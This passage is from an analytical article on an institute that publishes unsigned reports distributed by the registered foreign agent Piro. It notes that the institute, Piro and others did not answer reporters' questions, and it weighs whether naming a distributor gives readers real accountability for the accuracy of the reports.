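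404 Media asked Piro and the institute for comment, and neither replied. The Jerusalem Post approached them as well as LaPam and Havas, and its article contains no reply from any of the four. Gizmodo got no immediate answer either, but that means less because it sent its questions on the day it published.

Companies often ignore reporters, and FARA does not require them to respond. No later public reply from Piro, the institute, Havas or the Israeli government is known. Rosenberg's comment to Politico in August remains the only on-the-record response from anyone at Piro. Rosenberg defended the work in general and did not address any particular report.

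### Whether accountability is anonymous

A fair defence of the institute's sentence is that the institute promises only that someone with a name is accountable, and Piro has a name, an address and two known owners. People can sue the company, and the government can inspect its records or prosecute it. Many anonymous websites offer none of this. A junior researcher may have had no say over what went online, so naming that person would expose them to abuse without giving readers anyone who could fix a mistake, as Piro presumably can.

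The About page uses the sentence as a reason for leaving out authors, and it is much weaker for that purpose. Readers usually want an author's name so that they can ask whether a finding is right and who decided what to leave out. The institute directs them to a company that it describes as responsible for distribution. The institute's researchers are unnamed and, by its account, its funder has no part in the conclusions, so no named party has accepted responsibility for whether the reports are true. The promise that each report is on file is also uncertain, because the U.S. Department of Justice list has fewer entries than the site has reports.

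The second argument is stronger. The sentence is accurate about distribution but misleading about content, which most readers of an unsigned report will care about more. Piro could remove most of the objection without naming any researchers. It would need to state on the site that it is responsible for the reports' accuracy, name someone there who handles complaints, and publish corrections with a note of what changed.
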